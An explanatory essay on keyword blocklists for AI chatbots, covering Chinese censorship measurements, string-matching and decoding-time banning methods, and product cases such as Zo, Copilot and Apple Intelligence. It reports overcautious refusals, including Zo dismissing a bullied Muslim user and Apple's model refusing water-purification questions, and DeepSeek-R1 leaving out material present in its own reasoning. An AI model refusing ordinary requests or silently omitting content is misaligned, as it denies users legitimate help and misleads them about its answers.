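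A separate limit for each topic would catch a case that extreme, but not a modest difference between groups. With 20 questions on a topic, one refusal is 5% and two are 10%, so chance can make two equally treated topics look different, or hide a real difference. China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups, too many for 20 questions to include one about each.

It is also unclear whether the test covers the blocklist. Testers examine "the model's refusal behavior". Elsewhere, the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. If they test only that direct output, an answer that a keyword filter later deletes does not count as a refusal.

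No other test fills this gap, because the standard sets no minimum precision or recall for the keywords.

### What Chinese chatbots blocked in 2025

Outsiders mostly have to infer what is on these lists from how the chatbots behave. The most detailed evidence comes from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to be politically sensitive and put them to five chatbots in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each version five times in March 2025, when TC260-003 was current, and recorded the network traffic to see when a block occurred.

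| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

All five companies operated under the same recommended minimum, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Knowing that a provider has at least 10,000 keywords evidently doesn't help much in predicting what its users can discuss. A chatbot that blocked few questions isn't necessarily open, though, because the researchers counted only blocks by external filters, and a company can also train its model to avoid a subject.

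The filters acted at several points. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and these blocks recurred in all five trials. Some chatbots blocked a question after searching the web for it. All five chatbots also blocked answers that the model had already begun or finished writing, but much less consistently. Of 349 cases in which a chatbot blocked its answer to a question, only 29 recurred in every trial. Models word their answers differently each time, so a sensitive phrase may appear in only some of them.

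Keyword matching probably explains many of the blocked questions. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked on input contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a classifier might also block a bare phrase. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English.

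Some of the blocked answers were clearly not hate speech. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen's model wrote a short, accurate answer naming Xi Jinping, but the filter replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its answers to the same question in at least four of five trials in each language. The question is about China's political system, one of the topics the standard expects models to answer questions about.

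The experiment covered the political side of the lists, which outsiders have studied most closely. It did not test how well the filters catch slurs or whether they block harmless speech by minorities. The companies have also replaced the models since.

Blocklists are only one layer of control. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek-R1 through its API. The model rarely refused outright, but its final answers left out material that appeared in its written reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act. This can happen without a keyword match, so inspecting a blocklist would not reveal it.

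### How companies get a list past the regulator

A start-up faces the same filing process as Alibaba. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a member of a student start-up and asked sellers on Taobao, a shopping site, for help with the filing. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, estimated that the CAC would take about four months to review them, and offered a full refund if the CAC rejected the filing. The customer would still have to improve the model.

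This arrangement rewards documents that satisfy a reviewer, and a seller can meet the minimum length for a keyword list without knowing anything about the chatbot's users. More established companies such as RealAI also sell adversarial testing and monitoring after launch.

Providers can also write entries that are more precise than single words. An example in Alibaba Cloud's *Library management*, the instructions for its moderation service, matches a text only if it contains both "WeChat" and "part-time". An entry that requires two words will usually block fewer harmless texts than an entry for either word alone, but it counts the same toward the keyword total. Alibaba Cloud's customers can also exempt terms from checks.

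### Whether a minimum length helps

A numerical minimum is easy to inspect because an official can count the entries, in total and by category, and check the date of the last update without deciding whether any particular word is hateful. A small company also knows in advance how much work it has to do.

The category minimums are more useful than the total because they make providers cover groups they might have forgotten. Shutterstock's list would not meet the standard, and neither would most of Meta's Toxicity-200 lists. Requiring weekly updates is also sensible because new insults appear constantly.

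The total of 10,000 is harder to defend. A provider that has 4,000 well-chosen keywords must find another 6,000, and the easiest to find are spelling variants, obsolete insults and ordinary words with an offensive second meaning. Spelling variants and obsolete insults have little effect either way, but the ordinary words block acceptable text. This is a particular problem in Chinese, where a keyword can match characters from two adjacent harmless words. Deleting a bad entry also brings the provider closer to falling below the minimum.

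The length of a keyword list will also matter less as companies offer agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as making payments or sending messages. ChinaTalk points out that keyword lists and fixed test questions are poorly suited to governing agents. For example, an agent could reject rental applications from one ethnic group without writing any of the listed words.

Regulators could keep the category minimums and weekly updates but replace the 10,000-keyword minimum with a check of whether blocks are correct. The provider would draw a random sample of recent blocks for each category, have people judge each one, and report the results. This would take more work than counting entries, and someone would have to decide what counts as a correct block. The government would presumably decide for the political categories, so a list could score well while suppressing legitimate criticism.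 The provider could ask the people targeted by ethnic slurs to decide for that category.

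## Blocking thousands of phrases while a model writes

A program can check a finished answer against a blocklist of 10,000 phrases almost as quickly as against a list of ten. Enforcing the list while a model is still generating text is much harder, because some methods badly degrade the text and others slow the model to a small fraction of its normal speed.

### Searching for every entry at once

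*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a way to search for every blocklist entry in a single pass through the text. This is faster than searching for each entry separately at every position, where the work grows with the number of entries multiplied by the length of the text. Aho and Corasick developed the method at Bell Laboratories for a program that searched about 150,000 library citations.

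They explain it with a list of four words: "he", "she", "his" and "hers". The program first arranges the words in a tree, where words with the same beginning share a branch. "He", "his" and "hers" share the first "h", and "hers" continues from the end of "he". "She" has its own branch.

The program then adds fallback links, which it follows when the next letter of the text doesn't fit the current branch. Each link leads to the longest ending of the letters matched so far that is also the beginning of an entry. The link from "she", for example, leads to "he", so the program can continue towards "hers" without rereading anything. This is what happens when it reads the word "ushers":

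| Letter read | Position in the tree | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| u | start | none |
| s | "s" | none |
| h | "sh" | none |
| e | "she" | "she" and "he" |
| r | falls back to "he", then moves to "her" | none |
| s | "hers" | "hers" |

The program made seven moves for six letters. In general it makes fewer than 2*n* moves for a text of *n* characters, because each letter takes it at most one step deeper into the tree and each fallback takes it at least one step back. A 2,000-character answer therefore needs fewer than 4,000 moves, whether the list has ten entries or 10,000. Reporting the matches takes extra time, but a filter that rejects the whole text can stop at the first match.

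On a 1970s computer, going from 15 keywords to 24 raised the old library program's running time from 0.79 hours to 1.27, or about 60%. The new program's time rose from 0.18 hours to 0.21, most of which it spent reading and unpacking the citations.

A longer list needs more memory, and the program has to rebuild the tree whenever the list changes, which takes time proportional to the total number of letters in the entries. Neither is a serious burden at 10,000 entries. Developers using this method can also avoid WordFilter's substring errors. A librarian using the 1970s program could accept "ions" as a match for "ion" but reject "motion".

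The method requires fixed strings. Entries that allow any of several words in the middle of a phrase need a more general search, which can be much slower if the patterns are carelessly written.

### Holding back text on its way to the reader

How much new text a chatbot must hold back depends on the length of the blocklist entries. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, lets developers specify strings at which the model should stop. It holds back one character fewer than the longest string contains.

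If the longest string has 30 characters, vLLM holds back 29. When another character arrives, either it completes a match or the oldest held character is safe to show. A model that writes 200 characters a second produces 29 of them in about 0.15 seconds, so few readers would notice the delay.

One very long entry would lengthen this delay for every answer. A filter built on Aho and Corasick's tree could avoid that, because its current position in the tree shows which letters might be the start of an entry. After "ush", it would need to hold back only "sh". With whole-word matching, it would also have to wait for one more character to see whether the word had ended.

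Commercial services tend to check text in blocks. Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, gives companies access to AI models. By default, it collects one or more blocks of the answer and checks them before sending them to the user, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For Bedrock's agents, the default is a check every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Larger blocks need fewer checks but make the reader wait longer.

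Blocks can also split words. In AWS's illustration of a three-character setting, "Agent" becomes "Age" and "nt". A filter that checked each block separately would miss a listed word split this way, so it has to keep the end of the previous block and search across the boundary.

Even if the software delays text long enough to catch every blocked phrase before the reader sees it, a match may appear in the tenth paragraph, when the reader already has the first nine. The software must then either stop there or find another way to continue. Blocking the phrase during decoding lets the model finish its answer.

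### Banning tokens in advance

The simplest ban during decoding blocks a token for the whole answer. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also block every other word that the model begins with that token.

Banning only the token that would complete a blocked word or phrase is less restrictive. To block "catatonic", for example, the system lets the model write "cat" but not follow it with "atonic". vLLM's "bad words" setting works this way. But by the time the ban applies, the model has already written the start of the word or phrase and must continue from there. With a four-word insult, it may already have written the first three words, and its next choice for the fourth may be just as bad.

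An early experiment suggests how little such a filter can achieve. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Shutterstock's list to filter the output of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had the model continue each first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. The filter set a token's probability to zero whenever it would have completed a listed word.

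Google's Perspective classifier then scored the continuations, and the researchers counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. They also trained the model further on text with very low toxicity scores. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| What the model started from | No filter | Word filter | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 27% | 9% |
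| A non-toxic half-sentence | 48% | 43% | 23% |
| A toxic half-sentence | 88% | 81% | 59% |

This test is strict, because a single bad continuation out of 25 counts as a failure. Still, the word filter lowered the failure rate by only five to seven percentage points in each row. The measure probably overstates the filter's effect, because Perspective relies heavily on swear words and slurs and can miss hate that contains neither.

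Shutterstock's list was an odd choice because it consists mainly of sexual terms, and a better one might have caught more. But no list could have prevented every failure. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, filtered or not, to write at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Some of these prompts were harmless in themselves but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which many different insults could follow.

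These figures are outdated because GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, while current chatbots have had extensive training to avoid abuse. The experiment is still useful for comparing methods on the same model, and training on cleaner text did far better than banning words.

### Waiting for the phrase and going back

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove clichés, or "slop", from AI-generated fiction. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Their program, the Antislop sampler, enforces a long list without banning any token in advance:

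1. The model writes normally, and the software records the probabilities from which it chose each token.
2. The software searches the text for complete entries. These can be words, phrases or flexible patterns.
3. When it finds one, it goes back to the entry's first token and discards everything from that point on.
4. It lowers that token's probability at that position, and the model chooses again.

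The token "cat" stays available everywhere except where the model used it to begin "catatonic". A model can also build a banned word from different tokens, which is how one Catalan word escaped MinTox's ban. Searching the text instead of a particular token sequence catches such words. For ordinary entries, the sampler matches whole words, so "cat" does not match "cation".

The software reduces the token's probability according to this formula:

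*p*(new) = *p*(old) × 10^(−10*s*)

Here *s* is the strength of the ban. At 0 the ban has no effect, and at 1 it divides the probability by ten billion. Paech and colleagues call anything in between a soft ban, which discourages a phrase but lets the model use it when the alternatives are much less likely.

In their worked example, "tapestry" is on the list, *s* is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. The model begins, "The art of Tapestry". At that point "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. The ban divides the first figure by 100:

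0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099

"Tapestry" is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The sampler also uses a rule called min-p, set here to remove any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. This removes "Mural", so the model writes "Tapestry" again. The software then ignores the match at that position to prevent an endless loop.

A stronger ban would change the result. If *s* were 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be about five times as likely as "Tapestry". The effect of a soft ban on a word therefore depends on the word's best alternative as well as on the strength setting.

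### Two thousand to eight thousand patterns

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. For each method and list size, the model wrote 1,000 pieces in response to Reddit prompts, and GPT-5 scored them for spelling, coherence, repetition and general quality. With no patterns banned, Gemma's writing scored 67.8 out of 100.

The sampler suppressed every listed pattern at all three sizes, and the writing scored slightly above the baseline. With only 2,000 patterns, banning tokens in advance made the model unusable. With 8,000, its score fell to 28, and the output was full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages.

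*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly the damage that advance bans cause. Two models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using certain forbidden words. One method banned every token that shared a beginning with the root of a forbidden word. For the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, an average card blocked 469 of 262,145 tokens, although a typical card forbids only five words.

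One card blocked 2,171 tokens because a forbidden exclamation contained the Italian words for "for" and "the". The blocked tokens included both words and parts of unrelated words, such as *larghezza* ("width"). This rule is broader than banning only a first token, but it shows how quickly a ban can remove ordinary words. A list of several thousand phrases would contain many such common words.

Candussio and colleagues also tested a method much like Antislop's. It banned no words in advance and went back only after the model had written a complete forbidden word. With this method, Gemma used no forbidden words in its 194 descriptions, and the other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, used only a few. When Gemma was only told which words to avoid, about 7% of its descriptions contained forbidden words.

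However, about 6% of the descriptions written with bans during generation drifted into another language, while those written from instructions alone stayed in Italian. An operator with an English blocklist might therefore find a banned slur coming back in Spanish. Eight human players still guessed the right word more often from descriptions written with bans (38%) than from those written with instructions alone (23%). The test was small, but it agrees with Antislop's finding that precise bans need not spoil the text.

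Antislop's perfect suppression has the same weakness as MinTox's results, because the sampler bans exactly the phrases that the researchers count afterwards. New clichés can replace the banned ones, so the researchers ban a first set, generate more text and look for replacements. An operator who bans slurs would need to do the same, and the replacements may be harder to recognise.

### Training the ban into the model

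Paech and colleagues also developed a way to avoid the search and retries. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token it rejected and several plausible alternatives. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", the record might list "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as better choices.

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) then trains the model on these records. It raises the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token until they lead by a fixed margin. A penalty discourages changes to the scores of all other tokens, and a looser one limits changes to the scores of the tokens in the record.

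These restraints are necessary. When the team effectively removed the margin at which training stops pushing, the quality score fell below 20 and the model repeated single words. The team also compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers.

| Patterns on the list | Suppressed by FTPO | Quality after FTPO | Suppressed by DPO | Quality after DPO |
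|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO kept the writing close to its original quality and mostly preserved the model's scores on math and general knowledge tests. It was less effective on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where it suppressed 66% of 1,000 patterns. That model was prone to repetition after training, so the team changed only its last layer.

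Even 92% may not be enough for a slur. A trained ban is also harder to reverse, since an operator can delete a bad list entry in seconds but has to retrain the model to undo a ban built into it. The method may also suit slurs poorly because it learns from phrases the model has written, and a model that rarely writes a particular slur would supply few examples of it.

### The cost comes from matches

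The sampler's drawback is that it slows generation. On one Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, it cut tokens per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The same text would take about three times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one.

Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. The version they timed generates text in blocks and checks for matches only after each block, so it discards more text than necessary. Most of the slowdown comes from backtracking, which can happen hundreds of times in one piece of writing.

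A list of slurs should take much less computation to enforce, though this is an inference that the Antislop experiment did not test. The researchers chose their patterns because the model overused them, which practically guaranteed frequent matches, whereas most slurs seldom appear in a modern chatbot's writing.

The extra work from retries depends on how often the blocklist matches. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens and each match wastes 10. A list of clichés that matches 200 times per answer adds 2,000 tokens to each answer, which triples the work. A list of slurs that matches once in 10,000 answers adds one token per million. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive. Even if 3% of a chatbot's answers contained one match each, retries would add only 300 tokens per million.

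This estimate assumes that the list contains only slurs. If someone adds an ordinary word that appears twice in every answer, that entry alone adds 20,000 tokens per million, far more than all the real slurs combined. An operator could count the retries each entry causes and start by reviewing the entries with the most, since they are likely to be ordinary words. Users who deliberately ask for abuse would also increase the number of extra tokens.

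### Bans that yield to context

Paech and colleagues leave suppressing toxic text to future work. They also warn that their methods could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that people review any list before using it. Such errors are hard to notice when phrases are banned during decoding. If a user asks for dialogue in African American English and the sampler keeps replacing one of the dialect's words, the text still reads fluently and shows no sign that anything is missing.

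A hard ban can also cause a model to misquote. If a student asks for the exact wording of a 1930s shop sign that contained a slur, the model might substitute a milder word and present the result as the original. Masking the word in the finished text would at least show the student that the quotation is incomplete.

A soft ban seems to solve this, because the context of a famous quotation makes the original word very likely. To test soft bans, Paech and colleagues asked the model for a short story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. With *s* at 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the patterns in ordinary writing but fully allowed the phrase when the prompt required it.

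Allowing a blocked phrase when the model gives it a high probability works for clichés but is risky for slurs, because a user who demands a racist story containing a particular slur also makes that slur very likely. The sampler uses only probabilities, which can be equally high in a history lesson and a tirade. A hateful opening can also make slurs more likely, even without an explicit demand. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 was more likely to swear if the prompt contained swearing.

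Soft bans are therefore better suited to entries with common innocent meanings, such as the Greek word for "plant" that can also mean "nerd". An operator who wants to allow quotation of an unambiguous slur needs another way to judge the request's purpose, such as a classifier that examines the whole conversation. Without one, a hard ban with a visible mask is safer and doesn't falsify the source.

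## Product lists examined by outsiders: Coca-Cola, Zo, GitHub Copilot and Apple Intelligence

A badly chosen blocklist entry blocks the wrong text even when the software matches it precisely, and companies rarely publish the entries in their products. Outsiders have still learned a good deal about the filters in Coca-Cola's advertising tools, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, GitHub Copilot and Apple Intelligence. All four blocked ordinary names for countries, religions or minorities as well as insults, apparently because the companies wanted to avoid embarrassing subjects as much as hateful words.

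### Coca-Cola's 3,000 forbidden words

In January 2016 Coca-Cola launched "GIF the Feeling", a web tool that let people add a caption to a short looping clip and share the result as an advertisement. Customers wrote the text instead of a machine, but the tool's filter worked like the ones described so far. Coca-Cola had reason to be nervous because, as Veale recounts, pranksters had tricked its official bot into retweeting fragments of *Mein Kampf* during a campaign the year before. Jokers soon found the new tool too, and Digiday's *Coca-Cola's GIF maker is getting trolled on Tumblr* lists "diarrhea" and "divorce" among their captions.

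Ian Bogost, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran an English dictionary through Coca-Cola's tool to see which words it rejected. It rejected more than 3,000, according to RNZ's *Culture jamming, celebrity, and artistic expression* (2016), including "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". When the filter found a match, it deleted the caption and displayed "something went wrong", according to MediaPost's *Wacky Rules For Coca-Cola Ads*.

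Veale points out that few of the entries were offensive alone, but many could be parts of a racist epithet or an anti-corporate slogan. People could use "taco" in an insult about Mexicans, "igloo" in one about Inuit, and "capitalism" in an attack on a large corporation. A filter that looks up single words can stop an insult made of harmless words only by blocking at least one of those words everywhere. Suppose people write 10,000 captions containing "taco" and ten are racist. Blocking the word stops all ten along with 9,990 harmless captions, so the entry's precision is 0.1%.

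Entries that require two words together, like those Alibaba Cloud allows, would be more precise, but someone would have to think of each combination in advance. Coca-Cola had little incentive to make that effort. Blocking the word "tacos" is a minor inconvenience to a customer, but a single racist advertisement with the company's logo could end up in the news. Ethnic stereotypes are often about food, clothing and houses, so a list that blocks such words individually is likely to obstruct people who want to write about their own culture more than other customers.

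Coca-Cola made different mistakes in 2021, when it let customers order bottles with personalised labels. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies* (2021) quotes examples that CNN reporter Alexis Benveniste collected.

| Label the filter blocked | Label the filter allowed |
|---|---|
| "Black Lives Matter" | "White Lives Matter" |
| "Gay Pride" | "I hate gays" |
| "Hitler" | "I am Hitler" |
| "Nazi" | "I am a Nazi" |

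Techdirt infers from the third pair that the filter included a check on entire phrases. If an entry blocks a label only when it matches the whole label, "Hitler" and "I am Hitler" are different strings. Whole-phrase matching avoids the problem with tacos, because an entry can't block a longer caption that contains it. But it misses almost any hateful sentence that isn't listed in full.

The matching rule doesn't explain why "Gay Pride" was on the list, particularly when the company was offering a rainbow label for Pride month. According to Input's *Coke's custom Pride label wouldn't let you write 'trans'*, customers also couldn't write "transgender" or "Palestine". Presumably someone had listed these terms because they start arguments. In a later test of personalised cans, Fox Business' *Coca-Cola's personalized cans show inconsistent enforcement against disallowing controversial phrases,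 groups* found that the filter blocked "Jesus is Lord" and "Make America Great" but allowed "Defund the Police" and "Proud Boys", the name of a far-right group.

### Zo and the subjects Microsoft avoided

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations and also had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate its tweets. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

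An ordinary blocklist would have stopped Tay's slurs, but Tay also denied the Holocaust, which a bot can do without using an offensive word. To prevent that with a list, a developer has to block words for the subject itself, as Microsoft seems to have done with its next English-language chatbot.

Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo wouldn't discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter, or whether Hillary Clinton was a crook. After Zo rejected politics four times, the tester asked what it would like to talk about, and it suggested discussing who invented the first pickle.

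Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, published in July 2018, describes refusals more troubling than the minor annoyance of a chatbot that won't discuss Brexit. The writer, who had tested Zo periodically for over a year, told it "I get bullied sometimes" and received sympathy and a question about what had happened. When the writer said "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo's replies included "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Zo also brushed off a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah, but did not object to a mention of going to church on Sunday. If the writer kept raising a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

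A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and tried to reduce bias with machine learning, semantic models, rules and human intervention. Zo's filter may have been more than a word list, but it behaved like a keyword filter, giving much the same dismissive replies to a forbidden word regardless of context. Microsoft declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah". Shortly after Quartz asked about the refusals, Zo became slightly more tolerant of some terms. It tried to change the subject when users mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", but still eventually left the conversation.

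Zo avoided whole subjects but still insulted people. In one exchange it called the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the error.

Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, argue that blocklists prevent chatbots from talking about race in general. They use "race-talk" to mean all conversation in which race matters, including history, music, dialect and what it means for a child to be a person of colour in America. Racist talk is only part of this, but a list meant to stop it also removes words needed for the rest.

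Schlesinger and colleagues illustrate the loss with an essay by Gloria Naylor, a Black American novelist. Naylor remembered how people in her grandmother's living room took a racial slur that white people used to degrade them and gave it their own meanings. She wrote that if white people stopped saying the word, nobody in that room would believe they had stopped thinking it. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that deleting the slur from a chatbot doesn't remove racism and leaves the chatbot unable to follow a conversation like the one Naylor describes.

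Their own chat with Zo shows a different failure. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they asked what it thought, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. They found this racist because it treated thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable. No sensible blocklist would contain "Choctaw", and adding it would make matters worse for Choctaw users.

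Schlesinger and colleagues propose more ambitious remedies. Companies would pay people to collect many kinds of conversation about race as training data. Chatbots with limited expertise would pass a conversation to another bot when it left their subject, and developers would be able to adjust a neural network after finding a fault in it. They tested none of these remedies, so their criticism of blocklists is better supported than their alternatives.

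Zo's remark about the Qur'an suggests that a bot so limited would have said something terrible about Islam sooner or later. That is a good reason to keep Zo from offering opinions on religion, but it doesn't justify scolding a bullied teenager. Even with the same word list, Microsoft could have written a kinder fixed reply that expressed concern and suggested talking to a trusted adult.

### Copilot's 1,170 hashed entries

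GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a blocklist of 1,170 entries, which GitHub had stored as hashes. A hash is a value calculated from a word that doesn't show the word itself. To check a text, the software calculates the hash of each word and looks for it on the list.

Hashing a list of slurs keeps people from reading it directly, but changing one letter of a word normally produces a completely different hash. In practice, the filter can therefore match only whole words, unless the software also hashes parts of words.

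According to NYU's *Banned*, Copilot's list contained offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot didn't respond to a programmer's text if it contained a listed term, and it withheld any suggestion of its own that contained one. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach unsophisticated, "really just a list of bad words", and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. He suspected that, apart from altruism, companies wanted to avoid becoming "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry".

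Political words are often just data in a program. A delivery company's list of countries includes Israel, and election software has to name the parties. Blocking these words does little to prevent hate, since a programmer who wants to write abuse can type it without help.

Later complaints concerned even more ordinary words. In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user reported that completion stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex", and labelled this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were integral to their data and had nothing to do with politics. Programmers elsewhere complained about names beginning "trans_", which they used to abbreviate "transactional". One, who was writing a program to detect slurs on a forum, said Copilot wouldn't help until they removed the list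 of slurs from the file.

These reports are consistent with the filter Dolan-Gavitt described, but they don't establish that the 2021 list caused the problem. They mostly concern autocomplete, and some users found that Copilot's separate chat feature handled the same subjects. Users in the GitHub discussion suggested workarounds and asked the developers for a fix, but received no explanation there of which words stop completion or why. GitHub hasn't published a current list, so a programmer whose suggestions stop can't easily tell whether the cause is a blocked word, a bad connection or a model that generated no suggestion.

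### Apple's filters for each feature and region

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's devices, including tools that summarise messages, suggest replies and draw pictures. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists content filtering and "locale-specific evaluation" among its safeguards. In 2025 an outside developer published readable copies of Apple's filter files, which showed some of what these safeguards involved in practice.

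Apple had written separate files for different features, with versions for different regions and languages. The files specify three actions: reject the text, remove the matching words, or replace them with others. An entry can be a fixed phrase or a pattern that matches several forms. Apple's system is more flexible than Copilot's single list, but removing or replacing words can misrepresent what someone wrote, just as a hard ban during decoding can.

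People who read the files found slurs and insults. In the forum discussion *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, one reader thought many of them were there to stop the image generator from drawing a picture of a slur. Another found "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant" in the American list for suggested email replies. The Danish list contained the same phrases in Danish but apparently lacked terms this reader would have expected in Denmark, such as "migrant" or a derogatory word for Roma.

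The reader concluded that Apple cared only about avoiding bad publicity in America. The files can't show what Apple's staff intended, and they may have translated an English list simply because that takes little work. Meta's Toxicity-200 lists also began as translations, though Meta asked its translators to add local terms. Whatever the reason, Danish minorities would get less protection from a list that reflects American arguments about race.

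The harm from blocking a group's name also depends on the feature. If the software doesn't suggest a reply mentioning Black Americans, the user can still type one. A news summary that omits them is worse, because the reader doesn't know what is missing. Separate files let Apple block a name in one feature and allow it in another, but someone has to decide for each feature whether the benefit of blocking an entry outweighs the errors it causes.

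In 2025, Apple let outside developers build its language model into their apps, and some had trouble with its safeguards. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* on Apple's developer forum, one complained that the system rejected mainstream political news and any article about a death. Another, who was building an assistant for campers, said it rejected more than half of their prompts, including questions about purifying water. A third asked for the capital of France and got an error. The same question failed for other real countries, but not for the fictional Gondor or Westeros. By the next test version, the questions about real countries worked.

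The developer who asked about France suspected that country names were triggering a rule against politics. That is plausible, but Apple didn't confirm it, and a classifier could have made the same mistake. In a more recent complaint, about iOS 27 (2026), a developer reported that only some of a set of identical requests for song analysis failed. A fixed word list applied to the requests would have blocked all of them or none, so something else must have caused the failures. Perhaps the model's answers varied and only some contained a blocked term.

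Apple's staff publicly apologised, said they were working to reduce false positives, and asked developers to send in harmless prompts that the system had rejected, along with their language and region, because "the guardrails are influenced by locale". They also pointed to a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, but warned that the model might still refuse. In July 2026 a developer who had turned the guardrails off complained that the model still often refused to summarise political stories. Loosening a blocklist does little to prevent such refusals if the model also learned them in training.

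### The argument over secrecy

Companies have two good reasons to keep blocklists secret. People who know which words a crude filter blocks can evade it by avoiding them, and Veale suggests that this is why list owners are so guarded. Publishing a list also means publishing thousands of slurs, some of which may be new to readers.

Another, less respectable reason to keep a list private is that publishing it invites complaints about the harmless words it includes and the slurs it omits. One reader of Apple's files suggested looking for groups that Apple hadn't bothered to block slurs against.

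Both respectable reasons for keeping a list private apply mainly to slurs and their variant spellings, and hardly at all to terms like "taco", "bar mitzvah" or "gender". Someone who learns that Coca-Cola blocks "taco" might write a racist caption without it, but they could have learned the same thing when the filter rejected their first attempt. Most of the complaints about these products concern ordinary words. A company could publish the ordinary words and names of groups on its list and keep the slurs private, which would let outsiders criticize the most likely errors and do little harm.

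When everything about a blocklist is secret, the people it affects depend on luck to get it corrected. Zo became slightly more tolerant only after a journalist had tested it for a year and contacted Microsoft. WordFilter's list is public, so Schlesinger and colleagues could criticise its block on "Pakistan" without such testing.

Secrecy can also hide the fact that nobody at a company understands its list. Before Apple Intelligence, Apple filtered the engravings customers could order on its products. *Engrave Danger* (2021), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found 1,105 keyword rules across six regions, which treated racist and derogatory terms inconsistently. In mainland China, Apple also blocked broad references to the political system and general terms about religion and human rights. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) adds that Apple's Chinese lists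 were too similar to those in other companies' products to be a coincidence, and suggests that Apple may not have fully understood what it was filtering. A Chinese speaker with access to the list could have raised this with Apple years earlier.

One compromise is to publish categories. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI* describes Apple's 12 categories and 51 subcategories of risk, including one for hate speech, stereotypes and slurs. Users can see from these what Apple is trying to prevent, but a Danish user can't see whether the software will suggest a reply containing the name of their ethnic group. Publishing the procedure for choosing entries, as Meta has done for its slur lists, gives outsiders more to examine but doesn't reveal a bad entry.

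Independent auditors could read the full list in confidence. They would need to include people from the groups it affects, because a technical specialist may not know that a word is a common surname or a reclaimed slur. They would also need to see how often each entry matches and a sample of the blocked text. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that seeing a fault in a system doesn't make anyone accountable for it, so the company should have to correct each disputed entry or explain in writing why the entry stays. The public would still have to trust auditors whose evidence it couldn't inspect.

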